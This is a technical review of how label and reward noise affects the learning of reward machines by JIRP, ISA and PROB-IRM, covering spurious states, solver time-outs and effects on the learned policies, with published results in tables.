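
### "No machine exists" and "no machine found"

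A learner may return no machine for several reasons. If the sample is contradictory, no machine of any size can fit it, so neither more states nor more time will help. If the solver has ruled out every size up to a limit, a larger machine may still fit. If the solver ran out of time, the result doesn't show whether a fitting machine exists.

ISA can also fail because of restrictions on the machines it can learn. In the OfficeWorld experiments, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allowed at most one edge from any state to another and banned conditions made up only of "not" clauses. Suppose the detectors miss the office in one delivery and the coffee in another, leaving the goal traces {coffee} and {office}. Suppose also that {mail} is an incomplete trace. A machine that accepts on either coffee or office fits all three traces, but ISA would have to use a single edge that covers {coffee} and {office}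 but not {mail}. The two goal labels have no event in common, so only a condition such as "not mail" would work, and the restrictions forbid it. Adding states doesn't help, because each goal trace has to reach the accepting state in one step.

Published results often combine these cases. In the tables of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, an asterisk can mean that some runs timed out or that some runs never learned a machine. The latter can happen because the agent never reached the goal. Verginis and colleagues removed 12 of 75 floor plans from one baseline because inference took unreasonably long, but they didn't establish whether a machine existed for those plans.

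A time-out alone is not evidence of contradictory labels. Parac and colleagues found that ISA failed with perfect sensors on a task that required touching balls of four colours in order. They attribute the failure to a time-out after their training setup added many counterexamples at once. Because the labels were perfect, a consistent machine must have existed.

They report that ISA earned low returns in the runs with noisy sensors, but not how often it found no solution, ran out of time or learned a wrong machine. They have released the ILASP logs and learned machines, which could help distinguish these outcomes.

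## Oversized machines with states that encode detector errors

When corrupt traces don't contradict each other, the solver still returns a machine that agrees with every trace, so there is no sign that any labels are wrong. Some of the machine's states may exist only to account for detector errors, in which case the machine includes one-off errors as rules of the task.

### Why some machine always fits

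The tree-shaped machine mentioned earlier fits any sample whose traces don't contradict each other. Each state stands for a prefix, a sequence of labels that begins some trace, and the initial state stands for the empty prefix. An edge leads from each prefix to every prefix that extends it by one label, and it outputs the reward that the environment gave at that step. Two traces that begin with the same labels share a path. Since they don't contradict each other, they have the same rewards along that path, so the tree reproduces both.

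The tree can't be used for training on its own, because its output is undefined for any sequence outside the sample. The RPNI version of JIRP by Xu and colleagues therefore merges the tree's states. For instance, if it merges the state for {mail} into the initial state, passing the mail room no longer affects later outputs.

Two prefixes can't share a state if the same labels follow both in the sample but lead to different rewards or outcomes. With perfect labels, this never happens to two prefixes that take the true machine to the same state. A detector error can make it happen, and then even a perfect solver has to put the two prefixes in separate states.

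### One false alarm, two spurious states

Of the three correct Coffee traces used earlier, {coffee} followed by {office} reaches the goal, while {coffee} alone and {office} alone are incomplete. The smallest machine that fits all three moves from u0 to u1 on coffee and from u1 to the accepting state on office.

In the next episode, the agent passes the mail room, the coffee detector raises a false alarm, and the agent visits the office without coffee. This produces the incomplete trace {mail}, {coffee}, {office}. It doesn't contradict any other trace, because no other trace begins with mail, but the current machine accepts it and so must change.

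A learner that can draw any edges doesn't need a new state yet. The only arrangement that works has mail lead from u0 to u1 and coffee lead from u1 back to u0. The corrupt trace then goes to u1, returns to u0 and stays there at the office. Mail now counts as coffee, so the machine also accepts the trace {mail}, {office} and would reward the agent for delivering mail.

Sooner or later the agent does visit the mail room and then the office, and the environment gives no reward. This correct trace rules out the arrangement and forces the learner to add a state, u2. Mail leads from u0 to u2, and no edge needs to leave u2. In effect, the new state means "passed the mail room first, so coffee no longer counts". (ISA needs u2 one trace earlier, because its restrictions on edges rule out the first arrangement.)

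The tree for these five traces has eight states. In the true machine, the prefix {mail} leads to the same state as the empty prefix, and the prefix {mail}, {coffee} leads to the same state as {coffee}. The false alarm prevents the learner from merging either pair.

The table shows how the larger machine handles new, correctly labelled traces if the sample also includes a dead-end trace, {decoration}, which adds an edge from u0 to the rejecting state.

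| What the agent does | Labels | True machine | Machine with u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects coffee, passes the mail room, delivers | {coffee}, {mail}, {office} | accepts | accepts |
| Passes the mail room and A, collects coffee, delivers | {mail}, {A}, {coffee}, {office} | accepts | stays in u2 |
| Passes the mail room, collects coffee, passes A, delivers | {mail}, {coffee}, {A}, {office} | accepts | stays in u2 |
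| Passes the mail room, breaks a decoration | {mail}, {decoration} | rejects | stays in u2 |

The last row shows another drawback of spurious states. The learner already has an example of a broken decoration, but that example only constrains u0. It needs another one for u2, and in general it may have to relearn the task's rules for every state it adds.

Further correct traces can force the learner to add another state. Suppose the agent produces the trace in the third row. The learner can fit it by letting A lead from u2 to u1, so that A counts as coffee once the agent has passed the mail room. Two more correct but incomplete traces, ⟨{mail}, {A}, {office}⟩ and ⟨{A}, {office}⟩, rule out this shortcut and its alternatives. The learner then needs another state, u3, for an agent that has passed the mail room, has observed coffee and must still pass A. One false alarm has produced two spurious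 states, although every other trace in the sample is correct.

The learner can no longer fit every trace by adding states if the agent passes the mail room, collects real coffee and goes straight to the office. That trace reaches the goal but has the same labels as the corrupt one, so no machine fits both.

### How far one corrupt trace can inflate a machine

This growth has an upper limit. For JIRP, one can build a fitting machine by putting a small tree in front of the true machine. The tree contains only the traces that the true machine predicts wrongly. As long as the labels follow one of those traces, the combined machine stays in the tree and outputs that trace's rewards. At the first label that departs from all of them, it jumps to the state the true machine would have reached.

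A correct trace gets matching rewards inside the tree, because the sample has no contradictions, and the true rewards after it leaves. If the true machine has n states and the wrongly predicted traces have L labels in total, the combined machine needs at most n + L states, so a minimal machine can't be larger than that. By this derived bound, the corrupt trace above can add at most three states because it has three labels, however many correct traces follow.

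On uncompressed traces, L includes the empty labels. A single corrupt episode of 1,000 steps could therefore add as many as 1,000 states, but the smallest machine may need far fewer and reach the right answer by an absurd rule. In the earlier example, a real coffee reading came 12 steps before the office and a false one came 15 steps before it. The machine can tell them apart without counting to 15 by replacing u1 with two states that swap at every empty label, which records whether the number of steps since the coffee reading is odd or even.

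That machine has at most one extra state, but it rewards only deliveries that take an even number of steps. If the agent bumps into a wall once on its next delivery, the extra step makes the number odd and the machine outputs no reward. So a machine's size doesn't reliably show how much damage the errors have done.

### JIRP with noisy rewards

The most direct tests of an exact-consistency learner that keeps enlarging its machine used correct labels and noisy rewards. Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2022) ran these tests on JIRP in two environments in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*. They state that under such noise, either no reward machine is consistent with the agent's experience or the learned machine "explodes in size".

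The first environment, Mining, is a grid in which the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and bring the ore to a marketplace without stepping into a trap. The price of ore varies, so one ore earns a reward drawn uniformly from 0.8 to 1.2, and the other earns between 0.9 and 1.3. In the version without noise, the rewards are fixed at 1 and 1.1, and the true machine has five states.

The machine must grow here because a reward machine outputs one fixed number for each combination of state and label. Every delivery ends with the same label, the marketplace, but prices are continuous, so two deliveries practically never earn the same reward. Each successful delivery in the sample therefore needs its own state. Ten deliveries require at least ten states, twice as many as the true machine has. If two deliveries have identical label sequences but different prices, no machine can fit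 both.

Corazza and colleagues compared JIRP with two methods for noisy rewards. Their main method, SRMI, uses a known limit on how far a reward can stray from its average, and accepts a machine if every observed reward falls within that tolerance. One state can then cover all the prices of one ore. The other method replays each counterexample's path repeatedly (20 times in Mining) and averages the rewards before inferring a machine.

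Corazza, Gavran and Neider ran each method ten times and measured the reward averaged over the last 100 episodes. In the longer version of their paper (2025), they report that SRMI reached an optimal policy fastest in Mining. JIRP timed out, which they say happened because it kept trying to infer larger machines. All three methods performed equally well when the noise was removed, so the noise caused JIRP's failure.

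The second environment, Harvest, represents a farming cycle. The agent must plant, water, harvest and sell in that order, and it loses reward for breaking the sequence. The average reward depends on whether conditions are good, medium or bad at harvest time. The label is the full transition (the old state, the action and the new state), so it can't be wrong. JIRP timed out again. The replay method got stuck because it needed five samples of the same path, and the agent rarely repeated a path. SRMI learned an optimal policy. Without noise, the methods again did equally well.

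The experiments measured only reward and JIRP's failure to finish in time. The paper gives no sizes for the machines that JIRP inferred along the way, so the claim of an "explosion" relies on the authors' account and the argument about distinct prices.

That argument doesn't apply to label noise. In the Coffee task, every delivery earns exactly 1, and a single state can output that reward for all of them. Under reward noise, almost every successful episode is a counterexample, whereas a false alarm matters only if the true machine can't fit the resulting trace. SRMI's remedy doesn't apply either. A small tolerance can accept a price of 0.95 when the average is 1, but it can't accept a false alarm, because a label either contains coffee or doesn't.

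### Measured sizes when the traces are mislabelled

Parac and colleagues ran ISA with noisy event labels. They argue that explaining every noisy trace would make a machine overfit to sensor errors, but their paper does not report how many states ISA's machines had. Readers could count the states in the learned machines that the researchers released.

The closest published size measurements come from programs that learn formulas in linear temporal logic. These formulas describe sequences of events, such as "the agent eventually reaches the office". The learner receives positive and negative traces and looks for the smallest formula that is true of every positive trace and false of every negative one. As with reward machines, a large enough formula always exists if no trace is both positive and negative, because it can describe the first step at which each positive trace differs from each negative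 one.

Gaglione, Neider and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data*, compared an exact SAT learner with a tolerant one. Both try formulas of increasing size, starting from 1. The exact learner stops when a formula classifies every trace correctly. The tolerant learner treats the correct classification of each trace as an optional constraint and uses a MaxSAT solver to satisfy as many of these constraints as possible. It stops when the share of misclassified traces is below a chosen limit.

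In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested both methods on 148 samples generated from common formula patterns, then on copies in which 5% of the traces were misclassified. The time limit was 900 seconds. A formula's size is the number of distinct subformulas it contains.

| Learner | Time-outs, clean | Average size, clean | Time-outs, 5% wrong | Average size, 5% wrong |
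|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact SAT | 36 of 148 | 3.76 | 124 of 148 | 5.96 |
| MaxSAT, up to 0.1% errors | 47 of 148 | 3.47 | 130 of 148 | 4.89 |
| MaxSAT, up to 5% errors | 27 of 148 | 2.86 | 87 of 148 | 2.95 |

On the noisy samples, the exact learner's formulas were 59% larger on average. This probably understates the effect, because runs that time out produce no formula to measure, and the samples that need the largest formulas are the most likely to time out. The exact learner finished only 24 of the noisy samples, while the learner that allowed 5% errors finished 61, with formulas barely larger than on clean data.

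In the middle row, the 0.1% limit permits no errors in a sample of fewer than 1,000 traces. At that limit, the MaxSAT learner timed out about as often as the exact one, so its advantage at 5% came from the higher tolerance and not from the change of solver.

A closer fit can take much longer to find, even without deliberately added errors. Gaglione, Roy and colleagues tested their tolerant learner on 300 traces from a robot that pushes objects, 150 of one strategy and 150 of others. The learner took 37 seconds to find a formula of size 2 that misclassified 19.33% of the traces. It took 38 minutes to find a formula of size 3 that misclassified 15.67%, or 11 fewer traces.

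Accuracy scores can hide whether a learner overfitted or found no formula. *Learning Finite Linear Temporal Logic Specifications with a Specialized Neural Operator* (2021) describes a test in which 10 of 1,000 traces had inverted classifications. When a SAT method found no formula in time, the researchers scored it as if it had answered "true" for every trace, which gives 50% accuracy, so an average of these scores combines bad formulas with missing ones.

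These results are good evidence that exact learners produce larger descriptions when some traces are wrong, but the 59% doesn't transfer to reward machines, partly because it measures formula size rather than the number of states. The errors were also in the classification of whole traces, as if the environment had recorded a failed delivery as a success, while the events inside each trace were correct. A false coffee alarm can still affect the learner in much the same way, since in both cases the true description gives an outcome that doesn't match the recorded one.

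The amount of noise is less comparable. Gaglione and colleagues corrupted 5% of traces, but a coffee detector at the milder noise level of Parac and colleagues would corrupt about 65% of 500-step traces. The formula learners in Gaglione and colleagues' work also used fixed samples, whereas the counterexample loop in JIRP and ISA selects for traces with errors.

### Machines that are too small

A minimal learner can also leave out a state that the task needs. If the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine, as in the grid described earlier, the smallest machine has a single edge, from u0 to the accepting state on office. This machine is more exposed to detector errors than the true one, because one false office alarm makes it accept even if the agent hasn't collected or detected any coffee.

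Parac and colleagues remark that noisy detections may help by accident, because they can break the dependency between the two events. Whether they do depends on the error. Suppose the sample contains a correct delivery and an incomplete {coffee} trace:

| Detector error | New trace | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False office alarm before coffee | {office}, incomplete | The learner must add the coffee state |
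| False office alarm after coffee | {coffee}, {office}, incomplete | No machine fits |
| Missed coffee on a delivery | {office}, goal | The one-edge machine still fits |
| False coffee alarm | {coffee}, incomplete | The one-edge machine still fits |

Only the error in the first row helps. It creates an example of reaching the office without coffee, which could never happen in the real environment, and the smallest machine that fits this example is the true one. If the detector later misses the coffee on a delivery, the resulting goal trace contradicts this example.

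A more dependable remedy is to add artificial negative examples, which are traces that the machine would accept but the environment can't produce. Parac and colleagues cite earlier work that generates such traces up to a chosen length and relearns the machine until none remain. They note that the right length depends on the task and is hard to choose.

A learner that tolerates errors risks producing machines that are too small. In the formula experiments, the learner that allowed 5% errors produced smaller formulas than the exact learner even on clean samples, 2.86 against 3.76. Some of the gap may arise because the learners finished different sets of samples, but a tolerant learner can also produce a smaller result by ignoring valid traces.

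PROB-IRM has the same problem when its penalties are too low. Parac and colleagues varied the total penalty for unexplained examples on CoffeeMail, where the agent must collect coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. With totals of 100 and 200, ILASP favoured short machines so strongly that agents couldn't solve the task reliably. Higher totals worked better, though results varied more between runs. The researchers settled on 3,200.

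The balance between types of trace also affects the learned machine. An untrained agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee, so when Parac and colleagues gave every example the same weight, PROB-IRM's first machine on the Coffee task captured only the rule about avoiding decorations. They correct for this by giving examples of rare types more weight.

Parac and colleagues also construct a case with perfect labels in which PROB-IRM never learns the full task. The agent must visit either A or B, so the true machine needs an edge for each. Each edge adds 6 points to the score the learner minimizes, and leaving every example unexplained would add 10. The rarer of the two goal traces can carry a penalty of at most 5, so ignoring it always adds less than a second edge would. If the agent's experience keeps shifting between A and B, the learner alternates between a machine that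 accepts only A and one that accepts only B. ISA can't make this trade-off because it must explain both traces. Parac and colleagues consider endless alternation unlikely in practice, since each switch requires exponentially more new traces than the last.

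## Solver time and time-outs

A learner that looks for a minimal machine must rule out every smaller machine before it can return one with spurious states. Noisy labels therefore add time spent on failed searches, and if the solver reaches its time limit during one of them, the learner gets no new machine. But searches also slow down when the task is harder, the sample is larger or the solver may use more states, and most published time-outs involve several of these at once.

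### The SAT formula for k states

Xu and colleagues specify what JIRP's formula for k states must achieve, but they don't list its variables and clauses. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives a full encoding for a related problem, in which the learner observes an expert's behaviour instead of rewards. The encoding has one true-or-false variable for each combination of starting state, label and next state, which makes k²A variables for A labels. Clauses ensure that each state has exactly one next state for each label.

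This encoding represents the sample as pairs of label sequences. If the expert behaves differently in the same position after two sequences, those sequences must lead to different machine states, so Shehab and colleagues add a constraint for that pair. The number of pairs can grow with the square of the number of sequences.

JIRP observes rewards, so its formula can instead track which state each prefix reaches. The table counts the parts of such a formula for a sample with P distinct non-empty prefixes and rewards of 0 or 1. The example is derived, so JIRP's own code may differ.

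| Part of the formula | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Where each label leads from each state | k²A | kA + k²A(k − 1)/2 |
| Which state each prefix reaches | k(P + 1) | 1 + k²P |
| Which reward each state gives for each label | kA | kP |

The false alarm from the previous section shows how these numbers grow. The example starts with four correct Coffee traces: coffee then office (rewarded), coffee alone, office alone, and mail then office. They contain three labels and five non-empty prefixes. A two-state machine fits them in JIRP's format, which needs no separate accepting state, and the formula for two states has 30 variables and 43 clauses.

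With the corrupt trace {mail}, {coffee}, {office} added, which earned no reward, there are seven prefixes and the smallest machine has three states. The formula for three states has 60 variables and 121 clauses. Most of the growth comes from the third state, since the formula for seven prefixes and two states would have 34 variables and 55 clauses.

Uncompressed traces produce much larger formulas. Ten episodes of 1,000 steps contain up to 10,000 prefixes. If the labels are correct and no cell holds two objects, there are at most nine different labels, one for each of the eight events and an empty one. A four-state machine then needs about 40,000 variables and 200,000 clauses. False coffee alarms can coincide with any of the other seven events, which raises the number of labels to 16. If fitting the errors also takes ten states, the formula has about 102,000 variables and 1.1 million clauses.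 The errors hardly change the number of prefixes, because long uncompressed traces soon differ from one another even without them.

### Proving that no smaller machine exists

A formula with a million clauses can be easy to solve. The solver can accept a given number of states once it finds one machine that fits, but to reject that number it has to rule out every machine of that size. With nine states and 16 labels, there are 9^144, or about 10^137, ways to assign the transitions. A SAT solver doesn't check these individually, since one conflict can eliminate a huge number of them, but it must rule them all out before JIRP can move on to ten states.

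Many of the candidate machines differ only in how their states are numbered. If the initial state is fixed, a machine with nine states can appear in up to 8! = 40,320 versions. Unless the formula includes constraints to remove these duplicates, the solver may have to reject the same structure repeatedly.

Xu and colleagues mention binary search as an alternative to raising k by one each time. This reduces the number of sizes to test, but the solver still has to reject the size just below the minimum. A contradictory sample has no minimum because every size fails.

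They also acknowledge that the SAT approach doesn't scale to large problems. RPNI avoids these proofs and runs in time polynomial in the number of labels in the sample. Their published experiments used RPNI, so the results don't show how long the SAT version would have taken, even on correct labels.

### How many edges ILASP has to consider

ISA's search has a similar structure, but ILASP chooses edges and conditions instead of filling in a table of transitions. Parac and colleagues give the full list of candidate rules. For every ordered pair of different states, except pairs that start at the accepting or rejecting state, there is one rule that creates an edge. For each proposition, there are two more rules, one requiring the event for the edge to apply and one forbidding it. With s states in total, n propositions and at most one edge per pair, the number of candidate rules is:

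(s − 1)(s − 2)(1 + 2n)

The number of possible machines grows much faster. A condition can require, forbid or ignore each of OfficeWorld's eight propositions, so each edge has 3^8 = 6,561 possible conditions, and it may also be absent. The table applies this count to the earlier Coffee example, in which one false alarm and several correct traces led to two spurious states.

| States, including accept and reject | Possible edges | Candidate rules | Possible combinations | Where this size occurs |
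|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 34 | 4 × 10^7 | ISA's first attempt |
| 4 | 6 | 102 | 8 × 10^22 | Coffee with correct labels |
| 6 | 20 | 340 | 2 × 10^76 | Coffee with two spurious states |
| 10 | 72 | 1,224 | 7 × 10^274 | PROB-IRM on any OfficeWorld sample |

These derived figures are upper limits because many combinations are not deterministic, and ISA also excludes conditions made up only of "not" clauses, which removes 256 of the 6,561. The last row assumes that PROB-IRM's limit of ten states includes the accepting and rejecting states, as its list of candidate rules implies.

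An extra proposition also makes the search harder, even if it has nothing to do with the task. It adds only two candidate rules per edge, but it triples the number of possible conditions on each edge. For a four-state machine with six possible edges, that multiplies the number of combinations by up to 3^6 = 729.

With correct labels, ISA chooses from 102 candidate rules on its last attempt at the Coffee task. If it adds two spurious states, it chooses from 340, after failing with three, four and five states. PROB-IRM starts with all 1,224 whether or not the labels contain errors. Even so, ILASP took less than 0.01% of PROB-IRM's training time on the task at every noise level. Having many candidates doesn't make a search slow if a simple machine explains the examples well.

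### ISA's time-outs and the batching of examples

In the early experiments with correct labels, reported in *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced ISA, the time ILASP took to learn machines was negligible compared with total running time. CoffeeMail and VisitABCD needed more examples and more solver time than the simpler Coffee task.

Parac and colleagues had more trouble with ISA in WaterWorld, a simulation in which the agent floats among moving coloured balls. With perfect sensors, ISA timed out on the RGBC task, which requires red, green, blue and cyan in that order. ISA had succeeded on this task in earlier experiments by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues.

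Parac and colleagues blame the way their training setup handles counterexamples. It collects many episodes in parallel, checks them at the end of a training iteration, and adds all the conflicting ones to the sample together, rather than relearning after each one. Their training batches contain 32,768 steps, and a WaterWorld episode lasts at most 150 steps. If each iteration collects one batch, ISA may have had to check more than 200 episodes at once.

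If the current machine accepts as soon as the agent touches a red ball, almost every episode with a red ball contradicts it. The original ISA would store one of these traces and learn a better machine, which might handle many of the others. With batching, ISA stores them all, and ILASP has to find a machine that fits every one in a single search.

A shorter time limit may also have contributed. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allowed two hours for each learning task, whereas Parac and colleagues mention a 60-minute limit for ILASP in their PROB-IRM experiments. If they applied the same limit to ISA, some searches that would have finished within two hours could have timed out.

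Batching can't fully explain ISA's poor results on the other tasks. With the same training procedure and perfect sensors, ISA performed well on Coffee, CoffeeMail, VisitABCD and the two easier WaterWorld tasks, and its returns fell only when the researchers added noise. But batching may have made the noise more harmful. If every Coffee episode ran to its 500-step limit, a batch would contain about 65 episodes. By the earlier estimate, about 59 of them would include a coffee error at a posterior of 0.8. ISA would have to fit every one that contradicted its current machine in a single search.

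The paper's table of solver times covers only PROB-IRM. The paper explicitly attributes only one ISA failure to a time-out, the one on RGBC with perfect sensors.

The formula-learning test described earlier gives better evidence that errors alone can cause time-outs. The exact learner timed out more than three times as often on the corrupted samples, even though the number of traces was the same. In ISA's counterexample loop, noise can also enlarge the sample.

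### Noise also slows the tolerant learner

PROB-IRM can leave a corrupt trace unexplained, but its solver also slows down under noise on some tasks. Parac and colleagues measured ILASP's share of total training time. The table gives the average for each task, with the slowest run in brackets.

| Task | Confidence 1.0 | Confidence 0.9 | Confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | under 0.01% (under 0.01%) | under 0.01% (under 0.01%) | under 0.01% (under 0.01%) |
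| CoffeeMail | 0.02% (0.05%) | 0.21% (0.96%) | 0.31% (0.96%) |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% (0.26%) | 1.75% (8.54%) | 27.14% (75.42%) |
| RGB | 0.05% (0.08%) | 0.23% (1.09%) | 2.40% (7.10%) |
| RG-B | 1.38% (2.40%) | 0.53% (1.31%) | 0.56% (2.23%) |
| RGBC | 3.90% (13.53%) | 2.99% (15.24%) | 5.83% (30.66%) |

RGB requires red, green and blue in order. RG-B requires the same colours but allows blue at any point, as long as green comes after red.

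ILASP's share of training time rose most on VisitABCD, from 0.18% to 27.14%. If the rest of training took the same time at each noise level, ILASP would have run for at least 200 times as long. In the slowest run, it took about three times as long as everything else combined. At a confidence of 0.9, the median share was only 0.08%, lower than the 0.20% with perfect sensors, so a few slow runs must have raised the average. At 0.8, the median was 20.32%, so slow searches had become typical.

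This comparison may not fully isolate the effect of noise. The researchers say that the table covers all their PROB-IRM experiments. They tested longer tasks, using variants of VisitABCD, only at a confidence of 0.8. If the table includes those runs, longer tasks account for part of the increase.

Parac and colleagues conclude that ILASP's solver time generally rises with noise and task complexity, and that WaterWorld shows the same trend as VisitABCD. The RGB task follows that trend, but the average for RG-B fell by more than half when they added noise. On RGBC, the average was higher with sensors at 0.8 than with perfect ones, but the median fell from 0.78% to 0.48%, so noise slowed the slowest runs but not the typical one.

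### Why tolerance doesn't keep the search short

Parac and colleagues give two reasons why solver time rises. The sample grows during training, which makes each search harder. ILASP also guarantees the lowest possible sum of the machine's length and the penalties for unexplained examples. To do this, it raises a threshold until it finds a solution, and harder tasks need more of these increases.

Noise raises the lowest achievable score. In PROB-IRM, each edge adds 2 to a machine's length and each event in a condition adds 1, so the four-state Coffee machine described at the start has a length of 19. If it explains every example, its score is also 19. If errors prevent it from explaining examples that carry 5% of the total penalty of 3,200, it incurs a penalty of 160 and its score rises to 179. If no other machine scores lower, ILASP has to raise its threshold from 19 to 179 and establish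 that 179 is the lowest score. ISA's score never includes penalties, but it still rises because fitting the errors makes the machines longer.

Sampling also adds to PROB-IRM's workload, because it turns each noisy trace into ten possible versions, with each event present or absent according to its probability. PROB-IRM merges identical versions and drops any whose penalty is below 2. The penalties add up to 3,200, so at most about 1,600 distinct examples can remain, a limit that an exact-consistency learner doesn't have.

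These measures don't always keep the search within the time limit. Parac and colleagues say they chose a total penalty of 3,200 because it was the smallest value at which ILASP consistently found solutions within 60 minutes. This implies that some PROB-IRM searches failed to find one in that time at lower values.

An earlier version of PROB-IRM had more serious problems. Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, tested it on the Coffee task with noise in the coffee, office and decoration detectors. At a posterior of 0.5, the experiments did not finish in 24 hours. The researchers found that a posterior of 0.75 was a "soft limit" for using the method reliably. The method could handle more noise, but training time rose rapidly.

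With noise in the coffee detector alone, the same version finished at a posterior of 0.5. The task and the reliability of each firing were the same, so the additional noisy detectors caused it to time out. By the earlier formula, the coffee detector errs on about 1.9% of steps at a posterior of 0.5 and about 0.6% at 0.75.

The 24-hour limit applied to whole training runs, so it doesn't show how long a single search took. Parać and colleagues observed that their agents relearned the machine more often as noise increased, which would increase the total time spent on slow searches. In the 2026 version, the frequency of relearning stayed stable across noise levels. Parać and colleagues attribute this to collecting more traces before each check.

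They blame this same batching for ISA's time-out on RGBC. With a larger batch, PROB-IRM can estimate more accurately which traces are common, and it can ignore the others. For ISA, each conflicting trace in the batch adds a condition that the reward machine must satisfy.

### Time-outs with correct labels

Published runs time out often enough without noise that a time-out is not evidence of noise. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared ISA with and without symmetry breaking, which adds constraints to rule out duplicate machines that differ only in how their states are numbered. When they allowed machines with cycles and left out these constraints, one run on CoffeeMail and one on VisitABCD timed out. No run timed out with the constraints. Symmetry breaking made learning about ten times as fast on CoffeeMail, and on VisitABCD without cycles. The number and length of the examples barely changed,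 so the difference came from the search.

*Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) reports time-outs in small grids with correct labels and deterministic movement. Wu, Liu and Zhang compared their own RPNI-based state-merging method with two earlier ones. One uses integer linear programming to find a reward machine consistent with the data, and the other uses a hidden Markov model to infer a related automaton.

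| Grid | Task phases | Traces | Average steps per trace | State merging | Integer programming | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 3 | 275 | 26.7 | 1.3 s | 5.3 s | 104 s |
| 4 by 4 | 4 | 500 | 124.4 | 3.9 s | about 5,500 s | over 6,000 s |
| 5 by 5 | 5 | 6,000 | 257.6 | 56.1 s | timed out | timed out |

The integer-programming method is more comparable to JIRP's SAT search than state merging is. Its running time rose about 1,000-fold between the first two grids, while the total number of recorded steps rose 8.5-fold. The time for state merging only tripled. A learner's running time can therefore grow from seconds to hours on a slightly larger problem, even when every label is correct.

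However, the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase came from the task. The 5 by 5 grid had one more phase than the 4 by 4 grid, but its sample also contained about 25 times as many steps. Separating the two effects would require testing the larger grid on the smaller amount of data, or the smaller grid on the larger amount.

### Larger samples and larger machines

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues varied the amount of data on its own. They used a 25 by 25 grid in which some cells are open or blocked depending on what the agent has done. Their full method learns one machine to track these changes and passes that machine's state to the reward machine learner. They also tested a version without this information, in which the reward machine has to account for the blocked cells itself. The labels were correct in every run.

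| Version | Traces | States in the reward machine | Total inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1,000 | 2 | 412 s |
| Full method | 10,000 | 2 | 4,175 s |
| Without the extra information | 1,000 | 218 | 26,977 s |
| Without the extra information | 10,000 | 15 | 4,253 s |

With the full method, ten times as much data took ten times as long, and the reward machine stayed the same size. Without the extra information, the larger sample took less than a sixth as long as the smaller one. The smaller sample contained too little evidence to show which states could be merged, so the learner produced 218 states. Here the size of the machine affected the running time more than the number of traces did.

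The 218-state machine also shows that missing information about the environment can bloat a machine, so a bloated machine isn't proof of bad labels. But the example suggests how detector errors could slow even a state-merging learner that never has to prove a machine minimal. A false alarm can prevent valid merges, as in the mail-room example, and the learner must compare each state it can't merge with later candidates. Wu and colleagues prove that the running time of their method grows at most with the cube of the number of states in the initial tree. The growth is only linear in the size of the tree if the sample contains enough evidence to distinguish all the true states and cover every transition.

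The same experiment shows why learners compress traces, even though compression can make noisy traces more misleading. Wu and colleagues normally remove labels that they know can't change the machine's state, such as "no event". When they left these labels in, inference on the 10,000 traces took about 18 hours instead of 70 minutes. On the 1,000 traces, inference had not finished after 48 hours.

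## How policies perform when the machine was learned from noisy labels

Once the solver returns a machine, the agent uses it to learn a policy. Detector errors can harm that policy in two ways. In a machine error, the machine is wrong because the learner fitted it to false labels. In a tracking error, the machine is correct, but the agent loses track of the machine's current state because the detectors still make mistakes while the agent acts.

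In the main comparison by Parac and colleagues, ISA learned its machines from noisy labels and then used noisy labels to follow them, so errors could enter at both steps. Two other sets of experiments, one on house floor plans and one with handcrafted machines, come closer to isolating one kind of error.

### Machine errors and tracking errors

Suppose the agent has the correct reward machine for the Coffee task, but the coffee detector falsely reports coffee in an empty corridor. The machine moves from u0 to u1, and the agent goes to the office without coffee. That delivery fails, but the next episode starts in u0, so the error does not carry over.

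An error in the learned machine lasts until the learner replaces the machine. In the mail-room example, the spurious state u2 keeps the machine from accepting a real delivery after a visit to the mail room, even if every detector works correctly during that delivery.

The effect on the policy depends on which rewards the agent trains on. At each step, JIRP updates the table for the current machine state with the environment's reward and the tables for all other states with the rewards the machine predicts. In the pseudocode of Parac and colleagues, PROB-IRM trains its policy entirely on the machine's rewards, so with the u2 machine, a real delivery after a visit to the mail room would earn no reward in training.

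Parac and colleagues also use reward shaping, which gives the agent extra reward for reaching machine states closer to the accepting state. If no path leads from a state to the accepting state, as with u2, their formula sets the distance to a very large number. The agent would then receive a large penalty for entering the mail room and would learn to avoid it, but it could still deliver the coffee if another route exists. An agent can therefore learn a good policy from a wrong machine, so its return only indirectly measures whether the machine is right.

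An agent can limit tracking errors by keeping a machine-state belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After each step, the new belief in a state v is

b′(v) = Σ P(L) × b(u)

where the sum covers every state u and label L for which the machine moves from u to v. If a firing of the coffee detector is 80% likely to be right, one firing moves 80% of the belief from u0 to u1, and a second raises u1 to 96%. An agent that follows the raw detector output treats u1 as certain after the first firing. PROB-IRM takes its belief update from Li and colleagues, whose *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* deals with machines that the agent is given and does not have to learn.

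### How false counterexamples restart the policy

Noisy labels keep producing false counterexamples even after an exact-consistency learner has found the right machine, and each new machine normally requires a new policy.

To estimate roughly how often this could happen, suppose a trained agent has the correct Coffee machine and needs ten steps to reach the coffee and ten more to reach the office. By the error rates derived earlier, the coffee detector raises a false alarm during the first ten steps in 4.6% of episodes at a posterior of 0.8, and in 2.1% at 0.9. The agent then goes to the office too early, and the machine accepts the episode even though the agent delivered no coffee. A training batch of 32,768 steps holds about 1,600 20-step episodes, so it would contain about 75 false counterexamples at a posterior of 0.8 and 34 at 0.9.

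One of these is enough to make ISA discard the correct machine. Because Parac and colleagues check for counterexamples after each training iteration, ISA might have to relearn after almost every batch. Its policy would then never train for long on the same machine. If the new traces contradicted the old ones, ISA would find no machine. The paper doesn't report how often ISA relearned or what its agent did after a failed search.

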